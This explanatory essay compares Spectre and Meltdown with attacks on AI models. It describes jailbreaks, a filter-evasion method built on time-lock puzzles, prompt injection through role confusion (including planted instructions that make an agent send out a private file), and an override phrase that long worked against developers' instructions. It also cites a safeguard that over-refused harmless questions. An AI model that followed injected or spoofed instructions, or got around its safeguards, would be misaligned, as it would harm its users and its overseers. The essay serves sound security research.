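# Raising Attack Cost When a Flaw Cannot Be Fixed: Speculative Execution and AI Models

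## How speculative execution leaks data and how models are misled

Transient-execution attacks read secrets from the traces that instructions leave behind when a computer processor runs them ahead of time and then discards the results. Researchers disclosed the first two families, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. Chip makers could not recall the billions of processors already in use, and speculative execution, the technique behind the leaks, is a large part of why processors are fast. So chip makers and software vendors turned to mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it.

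Developers of AI models are now in a comparable position. Some inputs reliably cause a model to make mistakes, and a determined user can sometimes talk a chat model into giving help that its developer meant to withhold. Developers have not managed to remove this weakness through training. The safeguards they put around the model make an attack more laborious but usually make the product somewhat worse for everyone else.

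### Why processors run ahead

A processor works far faster than main memory. When a program reaches an "if" that depends on a value in main memory, fetching that value can take several hundred clock cycles, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Spectre Attacks* (2018), the paper that introduced Spectre. While it waits, the processor saves a checkpoint of its registers (the few values it is working on), predicts which way the "if" will go, and continues down that path. The prediction comes from the branch predictor, a circuit that records how recent branches turned out. If the prediction is right, the processor keeps the results and has saved time; otherwise it returns to the checkpoint, having lost about as much time as it would have lost by waiting.

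Speculative execution risks little work and usually saves time. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018), which describes a later Spectre variant, ranks speculating past conditional branches as the most important performance optimization in chips that execute speculatively, which include essentially every modern high-performance processor.

Returning to the checkpoint restores everything a program can read directly, but not the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Any data the discarded instructions fetched stays in the cache. Designers knew this, but before 2018 they assumed it did not affect security.

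### A bounds-check leak in four stages

Programs that look up items in a list normally start with a bounds check. If the list has 16 items, the program refuses a request for item 5,000. Without the check, it would return whatever is in memory where item 5,000 would be. Spectre variant 1 gets around the check without disabling it. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) divides this kind of attack into four steps, which variant 1 follows closely.

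1. **Mistrain.** The attacker calls the victim's code many times with valid positions. The branch predictor's record fills up with checks that passed.
2. **Mispredict.** The attacker now asks for a position far outside the list, at a moment when the list's length is slow to fetch. The processor predicts another pass and, while it waits for the length, reads the memory at that position. The attacker has picked the position so that a secret byte lies there.
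3. **Transmit.** The next instructions use the secret byte to decide which entry of a second table to load. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256 entries the processor might load, and it loads one of them into the cache. Then the length arrives, the check fails, and the processor rolls back its registers. The table entry stays in the cache.
4. **Receive.** The attacker times how long each entry takes to read. One comes back faster than the rest, and its place in the table gives the value of the byte.

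The victim's program doesn't need to have a bug. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, warns that recommended safety checks may even make a program more susceptible. But the victim's code must contain a suitable sequence of instructions, and this was an obstacle. Horn (2018), who found the flaws independently at Google's Project Zero, had not identified any exploitable instance of the pattern in existing code when he published. His demonstration against the Linux operating system relied on a feature that lets ordinary users give the system small programs to run. Web browsers offer attackers a similar opening because they run code from the pages a person visits. Kocher's team wrote a script that read private memory from the browser process running it.

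### Prediction in Spectre, faults in Meltdown

In Variant 1, the attacker makes the processor mispredict whether a check will pass. In Variant 2, the attacker makes it mispredict where a jump will land, so that it speculatively executes a fragment of the victim's code that is well suited to leaking data. In both variants, the victim's code reads memory it is permitted to read, but the misprediction makes it read the wrong part.

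Meltdown exploits out-of-order execution, in which a processor starts each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, rather than misprediction. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits in the address space of every running program so that switching between program and kernel is quick. According to Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, a supervisor bit in the processor typically determines whether code may access the kernel's pages. A program that tries to access them without permission causes a fault, and the operating system takes over. On the affected chips, though, the processor passed the forbidden value to the following instructions before the fault took effect. Those instructions could leave the same kind of trace in the cache. The attack runs entirely in the attacker's own program and does not rely on any code in the victim.

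Canella, Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Defenses against Transient-Execution Attacks*, also distinguish Spectre, which exploits misprediction in the victim's domain, from Meltdown, which exploits faults in the attacker's domain. They add that one must now regard Meltdown as a hardware bug. Spectre is harder to classify. Kocher, Horn and colleagues, in the abridged *Spectre Attacks*, trace it to the combination of several widely used features rather than to any one incorrectly built component.

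Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors. Lipp's team confirmed it on Intel designs going back to at least 2010, and the discoverers thought that almost every Intel processor since 1995 might be vulnerable. ARM, whose designs run most phones, said that some of its chips were vulnerable too. Spectre affected Intel, AMD and ARM processors, so desktops, laptops, cloud servers and phones were all exposed. Cloud customers had particular reason to worry because their programs may share a physical machine with strangers' programs. Horn had told the three manufacturers on 1 June 2017, seven months before the public heard. The discoverers wrote on their website that they didn't know whether anyone had already used the flaws in a real attack, and that an attack leaves no trace in ordinary log files.

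### How a small change misleads an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes this mathematically as a very small distance between the original and altered inputs that still changes the output.

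The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that their network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for a person to see. Each pixel's value changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

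Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that tiny changes to the input can mislead a model because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If every input moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the total. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total rises by ε × m × n. In a made-up example where ε is 0.007, m is 0.01 and n is 100,000, the total rises by 7, which could easily decide the label. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the increases and decreases cancel. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like one for the effect to carry over.

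That explanation from 2014 did not settle the matter. Rando, Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich write in *Position* (2025) that the field has still struggled to understand fully why these weaknesses exist. Two other observations from the early work matter for defence. First, the same altered image often misleads several models, so an attacker can prepare it on their own model. Second, the effect also occurs outside laboratory pictures. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, lists stop signs that vision systems classed as speed limit signs, and self-driving cars that swerved into the oncoming lane.

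### Jailbreaks, and what surrounds a chat model

A chat model returns text rather than a label, so an attacker tries to get an answer that the developer intended the model to refuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to get such an answer. Published techniques include role-play, persuasion spread over many messages, and putting the request in another language or encoding. Unlike the panda picture, most jailbreaks are ordinary writing. Rando and colleagues report that people were still better than automated search at finding the worst cases.

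Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that models can be misled because they receive a developer's standing instructions and a user's message as one run of text, and anything in that text can work as a command. Older attacks on software exploited a similar confusion between data and code. The paper reports that for 22 months, until July 2024, one short phrase telling the model to disregard what came before was enough to override a developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models.

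Developers therefore do not rely on the model alone. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes several layers around Claude Fable 5, which it put on general release in June 2026:

- **Refusal training.** After the model has learned from a very large body of text, developers train it further on examples of requests that it should decline.
- **Safety classifiers.** These are separate AI systems that screen what goes into the model, what comes out, or signals inside it, and that can block a response.
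- **Account controls.** The developer decides who may use which model, and on what terms.
- **Later review.** Staff or automated tools go through past usage to find abuse that got by everything else.

The outer layers can be separated from the model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to organizations it has vetted. Quartz reported that the two share the same underlying architecture and differ mainly in their output controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of such a model. Much of the case for letting the public use Fable 5 therefore depends on its outer layers.

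### The parallel, and where it first gives way

In both fields, the flaw comes from something people want. Speculation makes a processor fast, but it also lets the processor run the victim's code down a path that the program forbids. Chat models are useful because they can follow free-form instructions, and a jailbreak is such an instruction. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar tension even in image classifiers, between making models easy to train through linear behavior and making them resistant to small changes. They hoped that better training methods would eventually overcome it.

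Processor designers also neglected security to some extent. The security writer Bruce Schneier said in January 2018 that "in their rush to make computers faster, they weren't thinking about security", a remark he repeats in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018). This criticism fits AI developers less well, since they test for jailbreaks before release, but the dependence on a valued feature is common to both cases.

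The parallel is weaker when it comes to what the defender is protecting. A processor has a precise rule about who may read what. The supervisor bit and the tables that map memory determine which pages a program may access. This rule covered what programs read directly but not traces in the cache, and Kocher and colleagues complained that hardware and software developers had no shared understanding of what a chip was permitted to leak. Even so, researchers could tell whether an attack had worked by comparing the leaked byte with the byte in memory. Kocher's team reported that their unoptimized test program got fewer than one byte in 10,000 wrong.

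"Harmful request" has no such definition. Rando and colleagues contrast this with attacks on image models, where success means that a small change to an image produces a wrong label, and both the change and the error are measurable. For jailbreaks, researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also points to a lack of agreement on how models should behave. For example, some robustness tests treat copyright compliance as a security property. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), some professional testers were unsure how to classify a prompt that worked only some of the time, or an answer in which only fragments were objectionable.

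In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker said they had jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

Better wording of the rules would help only partly. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The group it calls high-risk dual use includes work such as writing exploits, which professional testers do every day with their clients' permission. Legitimate requests differ from criminal ones in who is asking and under what authority. The request usually doesn't include that information, so even a classifier that interpreted every word correctly could not reliably distinguish the two.

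### Attack cost and tax

When a flaw cannot be fixed, whether a mitigation is worth having depends on two quantities. The first is attack cost, which is the time, skill, money or computing an attacker needs to succeed. For processors, some of this could be measured from the start. Lipp and colleagues used Meltdown to read memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second. Horn's variant 1 demonstration read about 2,000 bytes per second after about four seconds of preparation. His variant 2 attack ran inside a virtual machine of the kind customers rent and read the host computer's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second, after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

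At 1,500 bytes per second, copying all 64 gigabytes would take about a year and a half, compared with a day and a half at the Meltdown rate. But an attacker who knows where a 32-byte encryption key is could copy it at the slower rate in a fiftieth of a second. Slowing an attack down therefore protects large secrets much better than small ones. The rates also don't reflect the skill required, which was higher for Spectre because the attacker has to tailor the attack to the victim's software.

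Jailbreaking a model mostly takes skill and search time. Two of the four axes in Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks are close to attack cost: how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack, and how hard the technique is to obtain (discoverability). A jailbreak that took months of specialist work and remains confidential scores zero for discoverability, but it gets full marks once somebody posts it publicly, so that work may fall only on the first attacker. Williams-King and colleagues draw the general lesson from computer security that defenders cannot keep up while new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences.

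The second quantity is the tax, meaning the speed, accuracy or usefulness that legitimate users lose because of a mitigation. Both fields have a perfect defence whose tax nobody would accept. A processor that never speculated would be immune to Spectre, but Canella and colleagues call the performance loss prohibitive. Rando and colleagues observe that a model that refused every request would be safe and useless. Real mitigations are less extreme, and their tax is uneven. Behrens notes that most processor mitigations do extra work each time execution crosses a protection boundary, such as the one between a program and the operating system, so programs that cross often slow down the most.

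With AI models, the drawback of a defense is often false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", which blocks some requests that are probably fine in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

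## How much of each flaw redesign and retraining can remove

People who call Spectre or jailbreaks "unfixable" can mean that some attack exists, that attackers can find one easily, or that no future design will help. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, Meltdown worked quickly and on most Intel machines in use in 2018, but the next designs removed the flaw.

### Meltdown disappeared from new chips and Spectre variant 1 did not

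Behrens lists the mitigations that Linux turned on by default for eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. Only two, Intel's Broadwell and Skylake, needed the Meltdown mitigation. All eight needed index masking, a software measure against variant 1 that replaces an out-of-range list position with a harmless one before the processor can use it. The Meltdown mitigation was one of those that slowed processors the most, so newer chips also regained much of the lost speed.

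Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a table of its supported processors, shows the same split in 2026. An old Haswell server chip needs software protection against both Meltdown and variant 1. The table lists Panther Lake, sold as Core Ultra Series 3, as "Not Affected" by Meltdown, a label that also covers flaws Intel has fixed in hardware. For variant 1 it still lists "Software", and Intel offers software makers options including masking, instructions that hold back speculation, and moving secrets into a separate process.

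A chip has enough information to stop Meltdown. The supervisor bit marks kernel memory as off limits, and no correct program needs the result of a forbidden read, so a designer can safely withhold it. Variant 1 does not violate any memory permission. It breaks a rule that exists only in the program's own "if", such as the rule that a 16-item list has no item 5,000, and the purpose of speculation is to guess the outcome of that "if". The processor cannot distinguish the dangerous read from the huge number of harmless ones that follow correct guesses.

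Other variants fall in between. In variant 4, or speculative store bypass, the processor predicts that a read does not depend on an earlier, unfinished write, and so picks up an out-of-date value. Panther Lake's entries for variants 2 and 4 both read "Hardware + Software", meaning that the chip contains a mitigation but still needs software to enable or complete it. Intel has reserved a bit for chips to report that they are immune to variant 4, but in 2022 Behrens knew of no Intel or AMD processor that set it.

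### Software on its own cannot protect a shared address space

An address space is the range of memory that one running program can reach. Language designers had long assumed that untrusted code could safely share an address space with other code if the programming language restricted what it could access. In JavaScript, for instance, a script cannot name a memory address, and every list index is checked to make sure it is within bounds. McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* that no language restrictions could protect secrets within a shared address space on the processors of the day. They worked at Google on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and had both attacked and defended it.

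Their argument begins with a mathematical model. A processor has visible state, the registers and memory that a program can read, and hidden state, such as the contents of the cache and the branch predictor's record. The processor counts as correct if its visible state is right, so many hidden states can correspond to one visible state. A program can therefore store a bit in the hidden state, as Spectre does in the cache, without changing the visible state. Optimizations make some hidden states faster than others, so a program with a clock can read the bit back even if the manufacturer made no mistake.

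A coarser clock doesn't close the channel, because a program can amplify the timing difference until the clock registers it. In the team's tests, a C++ program with a precise timer leaked more than 1,000 bytes per second, and JavaScript with a coarse timer still leaked more than 10.

Speculation then puts secrets into that channel. McIlroy and colleagues describe a "universal read gadget", a procedure that follows all the rules of its language yet returns any chosen bit of the process's memory. They list eight language features that such gadgets could exploit, from bounds checks to ordinary function calls, and built working gadgets using many of them.

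They also tried to defend V8 in software. The table gives the slowdown they measured on Octane, a JavaScript benchmark.

| Mitigation in V8 | Slowdown | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A barrier to speculation at every branch | 2.8 times | Variants 2 and 4 |
| Masking of list positions | 10% | Checks other than bounds checks; variants 2 and 4 |
| Masking of every memory read after a wrong guess at a branch | 19% | Variants 2 and 4 |
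| Replacing indirect jumps with a sequence that avoids the usual predictor | 1.52 times | Variants 1 and 4 |

Variant 1 came closest to having a full defence. The general form of masking keeps a value in a register that becomes zero whenever the processor follows the wrong side of a branch, and multiplies every memory address by that value, so a wrong guess can only read address zero. McIlroy and colleagues sketched a proof, within their model, that this works. They gave up on Variant 4, which, they wrote, "defeats everything we could think of". They would have had to redesign the compiler's back end and then protect millions of lines of C++ in the rest of the browser with defences nobody had yet designed. The defences they did have were fragile, and an optimization that one engineer added to V8 silently removed some of them. Chrome moved to running each site in its own process and relying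 on the hardware to keep processes apart.

The paper contains one general result, that fast hardware plus a clock gives a hidden channel, and a record of software defences that proved leaky, slow or both. The record is good evidence because the team had every reason to want an easier answer, but it doesn't prove that no software defence could work. It also concerns existing chips, and for future ones the team called hardware mitigation "a completely open design problem".

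### Newer designs change the chip as well

Seven years on, researchers have partial answers to that problem. *Triosecuris* (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with variant 1, variant 2 and a relative of variant 2 that exploits predictions about where a function will return. Software checks fail against variant 2 because the attacker can steer speculation to any address, including one just past the check. *Triosecuris* gets around this by using a feature that Intel built against a different kind of attack, which lets indirect jumps land only on specially marked instructions. The compiler can then put a check at every permitted landing point.

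Before calling a function, the program saves the address it intends to call, and the function then checks that address against its own. In normal execution the two always match, so a mismatch means the processor guessed wrong, and the program sets a flag that blanks out memory addresses and anything else that could leak through timing. This is the idea behind V8's masking, with the hardware guaranteeing that speculation cannot skip the check.

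Baumann and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that any program hardened this way leaks no more with speculation than the original leaks without it. The result applies to ordinary programs as well as cryptographic code written under strict rules. The proof assumes an idealized version of the Intel feature and simple programming languages, and it does not cover variant 4. Nobody has yet implemented the method in a production compiler, so its effect on speed is unknown.

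*dfence* (2026) addresses the case that the V8 team could not solve. It introduces fine-grained barriers that stop speculation only where a program needs them, using a small change to the processor and a formally proven method for verifying that the compiler has inserted them correctly. On Proteus, an open processor core, it protected against variant 1, variant 4 and a close relative of variant 4, at an average overhead of less than 1%. This is much lower than V8's overhead, but a commercial chip speculates much more aggressively than a research core and could well have a higher overhead.

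Both designs need new or recompiled software. A defence built entirely into the chip would also protect old programs, and several such schemes appeared to have acceptable overhead in simulation. *ShadowBinding* (Kvalsvik and Själander, 2025) implements two of the leading schemes at circuit level. One, Non-Speculative Data Access, does not pass a speculatively loaded value to any other instruction until the processor has confirmed that the load was legitimate. The other, Speculative Taint Tracking, lets harmless arithmetic use the value and blocks only instructions whose effects an attacker could observe.

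Earlier estimates put the loss at roughly 8% to 11% of the instructions completed per clock cycle. Kvalsvik and Själander measured losses of 15% to 26% on their fastest core. The extra circuitry for taint tracking also forced a slower clock, which simulators tend to miss. In the original taint-tracking design, the chip has to work out several instructions' dependencies one after another within a single cycle, and this chain gets longer on wider processors. With clock speed included, the original design reduced performance by 35% and an improved version reduced it by 27%. Non-Speculative Data Access lost the most instructions per cycle but had the smallest total loss, 22%, because its simpler circuitry did not slow the clock. Losses were larger on faster cores, and the researchers expect well over 30% on a leading commercial design.

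McIlroy and colleagues were therefore right that software alone is not enough, because each of these defences relies on something in the chip. Their title, "Spectre is here to stay", has held up less well. Manufacturers still ship chips with Variant 1 even though workable designs for removing it exist, because the hardware-only designs slow chips too much and the combined ones require coordinated changes from chip makers, compiler writers and software vendors.

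### Training image classifiers on the worst case

Image models have no supervisor bit to enforce, so researchers have tried to train the weakness away. The standard method, adversarial training, follows a formula that Madry, Makelov and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

minimize over θ: the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

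Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f the classifier and θ its adjustable parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The attacker may add any change δ whose size stays within the perturbation budget ε. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the original pictures, while adversarial training minimizes it on the version of each picture that has the highest loss within that budget.

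In practice, each training step contains a small attack. The program starts from a picture, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims the total change back to the budget, and repeats this several times. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered picture. The extra passes through the model mean that training takes several times as much computation.

Redesign and retraining can make image classifiers more resistant to attack, up to a point. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, an undefended classifier can get more than 99% of ordinary pictures right but almost none under a strong attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 73.7% under attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255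 of the brightness range. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) raised accuracy under attack to 75.3%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the best MeanSparse model got 62.1% right under attacks limited to half that change per pixel value. It got about 79% of ordinary photographs right, compared with about 91% for the best undefended models.

These were the records in 2024, and newer models may have passed them. On ordinary pictures, the defended models were less accurate than the best undefended ones by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet. Part of the ImageNet gap probably comes from the larger training sets behind the best undefended models. Attacks too faint for most people to notice still succeeded on about a quarter of the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and well over a third of the photographs in ImageNet.

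More computing would not close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from the trend across model sizes that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some alterations had changed what the picture showed. The original labels for those pictures were no longer right, so a perfect score would not be desirable.

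### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attack used in training may miss the worst change to an input, and a better attack can later find it. Certified robustness aims to prove that no change up to a certain size alters the label.

The method that scaled to large networks is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Instead of classifying a picture once, the program makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. Suppose the top label has probability at least p_A under this noise, and every other label has probability at most p_B. Then no change of total length less than R can alter the answer, where

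R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative function. The length is the ordinary Euclidean one: square every pixel change, add them up and take the root. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R comes to 0.64.

The proof works because a small shift of the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that get each label cannot change by much. If the top label leads by a wide margin, it still leads after the shift. The formula also shows a tradeoff: a larger σ extends the radius, but the added noise makes the classifier's labels less consistent, which lowers p_A. Because the program estimates the probabilities from samples, each certificate takes many runs of the classifier and holds with high confidence, not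 certainty.

Cohen and his co-authors certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised that to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by first removing the noise with a separate image-generating model. But the radius is tiny. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. The attacks in the ImageNet benchmark above can be twelve times as long.

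For most pictures, a proof can rule out every attack within a small enough radius. The proof does not cover larger changes, and an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign has no reason to stay within the radius. The idea of a radius hardly applies to a chat model, since the attacker can rewrite the entire prompt.

### A filter much weaker than its model

The best-known theorem about chat models is a negative result from *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), which studied safety classifiers, called filters, that screen prompts from outside the model. Developers generally make a filter much smaller than the model it guards, to save money and avoid delays. The paper showed that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power.

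The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights once it is in use. It must let ordinary prompts through with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything. These prompts come from a generator that must be able to produce a great many different ones. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a set amount of computation, even with many computers in parallel.

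A classic puzzle of this kind uses repeated squaring. Take a number n that is the product of two secret primes p and q, and a random starting number r. The solution is what remains after squaring r a total of t times, always keeping only the remainder on division by n:

s = r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to do all t squarings in order. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, for example, the long way takes ten squarings to reach 16. The shortcut replaces 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by 60, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, the maker can choose t to make the long way take as long as they like, while the shortcut still takes an instant.

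The proof turns this into a jailbreak in outline as follows.

1. The attacker makes a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the filter can run, and encrypts a harmful request with the solution as the key. With some extra work, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A language model uses random bits whenever it picks its next word. The attacker generates an ordinary prompt with G but supplies the disguised bits in place of real random ones.
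3. The filter receives a prompt that reads like any other. To spot the difference it would have to tell the disguised bits from random ones, which by assumption takes longer than it has.
4. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The second and fourth steps require choosing words in a way that someone can reverse exactly. Normally this is impossible because, if three of four random values lead to the same word, no one can tell from the word which of the three came up. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the unused randomness forward into the choice of the next word, so that someone can recover all of it from the finished text.

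The fourth step also contains the main limitation. No ordinary model has a routine for recovering hidden bits and solving puzzles in them, so the proof constructs a model that does. The theorem shows that for every generator of ordinary prompts, there is some model that cannot be protected by any filter much faster than the model itself. It does not show that this is true of every model. Ball and colleagues answer that a regulator who imposes a filter from outside, without access to the weights, needs one that works for all models. That is a fair answer for the regulator, but a developer guarding one known model only needs a filter that works for that model.

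A second theorem shows that a filter that reads the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. The theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognize, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear years later. Ball and colleagues note that if anyone can easily tell that an answer is harmful, a filter for it is trivial to build.

They also tested two small filters from 2024 on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them and ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers hid the prompts under simple encodings that a capable model can undo, Llama Guard 2 missed between 66% and 88%, even without a time-lock puzzle. This suggests that the imbalance the theorem exploits is real, at least for filters of this size.

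The theorem does not cover filters with computing power comparable to the model's, or filters that read the model's internal signals, as some of the classifiers around current models do. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs both comparable computing power and access to those signals. They have shown only that a filter with less computing power and no such access is not enough for some models. They do not settle whether a filter with both would be enough.

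### Models judge who is speaking by style

The alternative to outside filters is to repair the model. Williams-King and colleagues blamed jailbreaks partly on models receiving instructions and data in a single run of text. Developers mark each part of that text with a role tag, which shows whether it came from the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning or an outside tool such as a web browser. They then train the model to give some roles more authority than others. The tags are supposed to stop prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should only have read, such as a web page or email.

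In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models largely ignore the tags and infer the speaker from the text's style. They tested six OpenAI models that refused nearly all plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks. When the request came with text in the style of a model's private reasoning, the models complied about 60% of the time. Absurd reasons in that text worked almost as well as plausible ones, but rewording the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

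The researchers built "role probes", simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text under different tags, so the probes could only learn the effect of the tags. They then relabelled real users' messages as tool output. In four models with public weights, the probes still assigned the text to the user with a probability of 76% to 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make a software agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

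This helps explain why retraining has not fully removed the flaw. Ye and colleagues argue that current training mostly teaches models to recognize known attacks, and that relying on recognition interferes with a model's normal work. If a model must distrust anything that sounds like its own reasoning, it must also distrust its real reasoning. If it treats every request to upload a file as suspect, it will refuse its user's legitimate requests.

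The newest models have the same weakness. In October 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compared fake user instructions planted in tool output with the same instructions from the real user. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the planted instructions worked between 63% and 104% as often as the genuine ones. In a simpler test, the planted instructions succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which they succeeded 72.5% of the time. These tests let the attacker insert any text, but a real tool might strip out some of it.

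The finding is odd because the problem has an easy correct solution. The software around a model separates messages with reserved markers that no user or web page can produce. The model only has to look back to the latest genuine marker and read the role that follows it, which Edelman and colleagues point out a two-layer network could do. But in ordinary training conversations, style and lookalike markers identify the speaker just as well, so training does not push the model towards the reliable rule. In a small artificial setting, training against attacks that imitate a speaker's style made the model more vulnerable to attacks that imitate the markers. Similar training on a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, also failed to stop attacks that imitate the markers.

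Edelman and colleagues then turned the probes into a detector. The surrounding software knows the true source of every message, so it can raise an alarm whenever the model's internal estimate of the source differs. Probes trained only on random text separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly, with very little computation. Other groups have proposed changing the models, such as by attaching a role signal to every piece of text or feeding each role through its own channel. They report better resistance, but they did not test against forged markers.

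### Which claim the evidence supports

News coverage has tended to merge these claims. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the filter result to any filter-based system and any future technology, which is much more than Ball and colleagues proved. MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026) opens by calling full security impossible. Ye told the magazine there was "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable", but the ICML paper lists clean separation of roles as an open question for model design and training.

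The evidence supports the claim that some attack exists on today's models and on today's chips without their software mitigations. For chat models, the evidence comes from experiments, in which researchers keep finding attacks on every leading model they test. The theorem adds only that no single filter that uses little compute can protect all conceivable models.

How much effort it takes to find an attack depends on the target and the date. McIlroy and colleagues found variant 1 "quite simple to exploit", while their variant 4 attack succeeded 0.01% of the time at first and 20% after much refinement. Ye's attack took one automated message with no trial and error, yet it worked on 17% to 52% of requests to the GPT-5 models and on more than 80% for the other three. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told MIT Technology Review that leading models are "much harder to prompt-inject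 now", though he doubted that this was enough for highly sensitive uses. No theorem here sets a minimum or maximum for the effort needed to attack a particular deployed model.

The claim that no future design will help has the least support. Chip makers removed the Meltdown flaw, and researchers have proved or measured defences against the main Spectre variants. For role confusion, there is a correct rule simple enough for a tiny network, and the open problem is getting large models to learn it.

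Role confusion explains attacks in which text impersonates a more trusted source, but not those in which a real user invents a job, a client or a permission. Even a model that always identified the source of its text correctly could still be misled by such a lie. Neither a better architecture nor more training can supply the missing facts about who is asking, though a developer who checks customers' identities sometimes can.

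## How attack cost is measured

Tests of AI safeguards usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack got the model to fulfill. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as many attempts.

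Other branches of computer security rate a system by its work factor, the computing effort an attacker needs to breach it. Testers of AI models have also begun to measure effort, but they don't agree on a unit. Some count queries or hours of expert time, others count dollars or computation, and each unit leaves out some resource that a real attacker would need.

### Cost per success

The simplest measure divides what an attacker spends by how often the attack works:

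expected cost per success = average spending per attempt ÷ success rate per attempt

If every attempt costs c on average and has the same chance p of success, the expected cost of a successful attack is E = c/p. The attacker always makes a first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again, so E = c + (1 − p)E.

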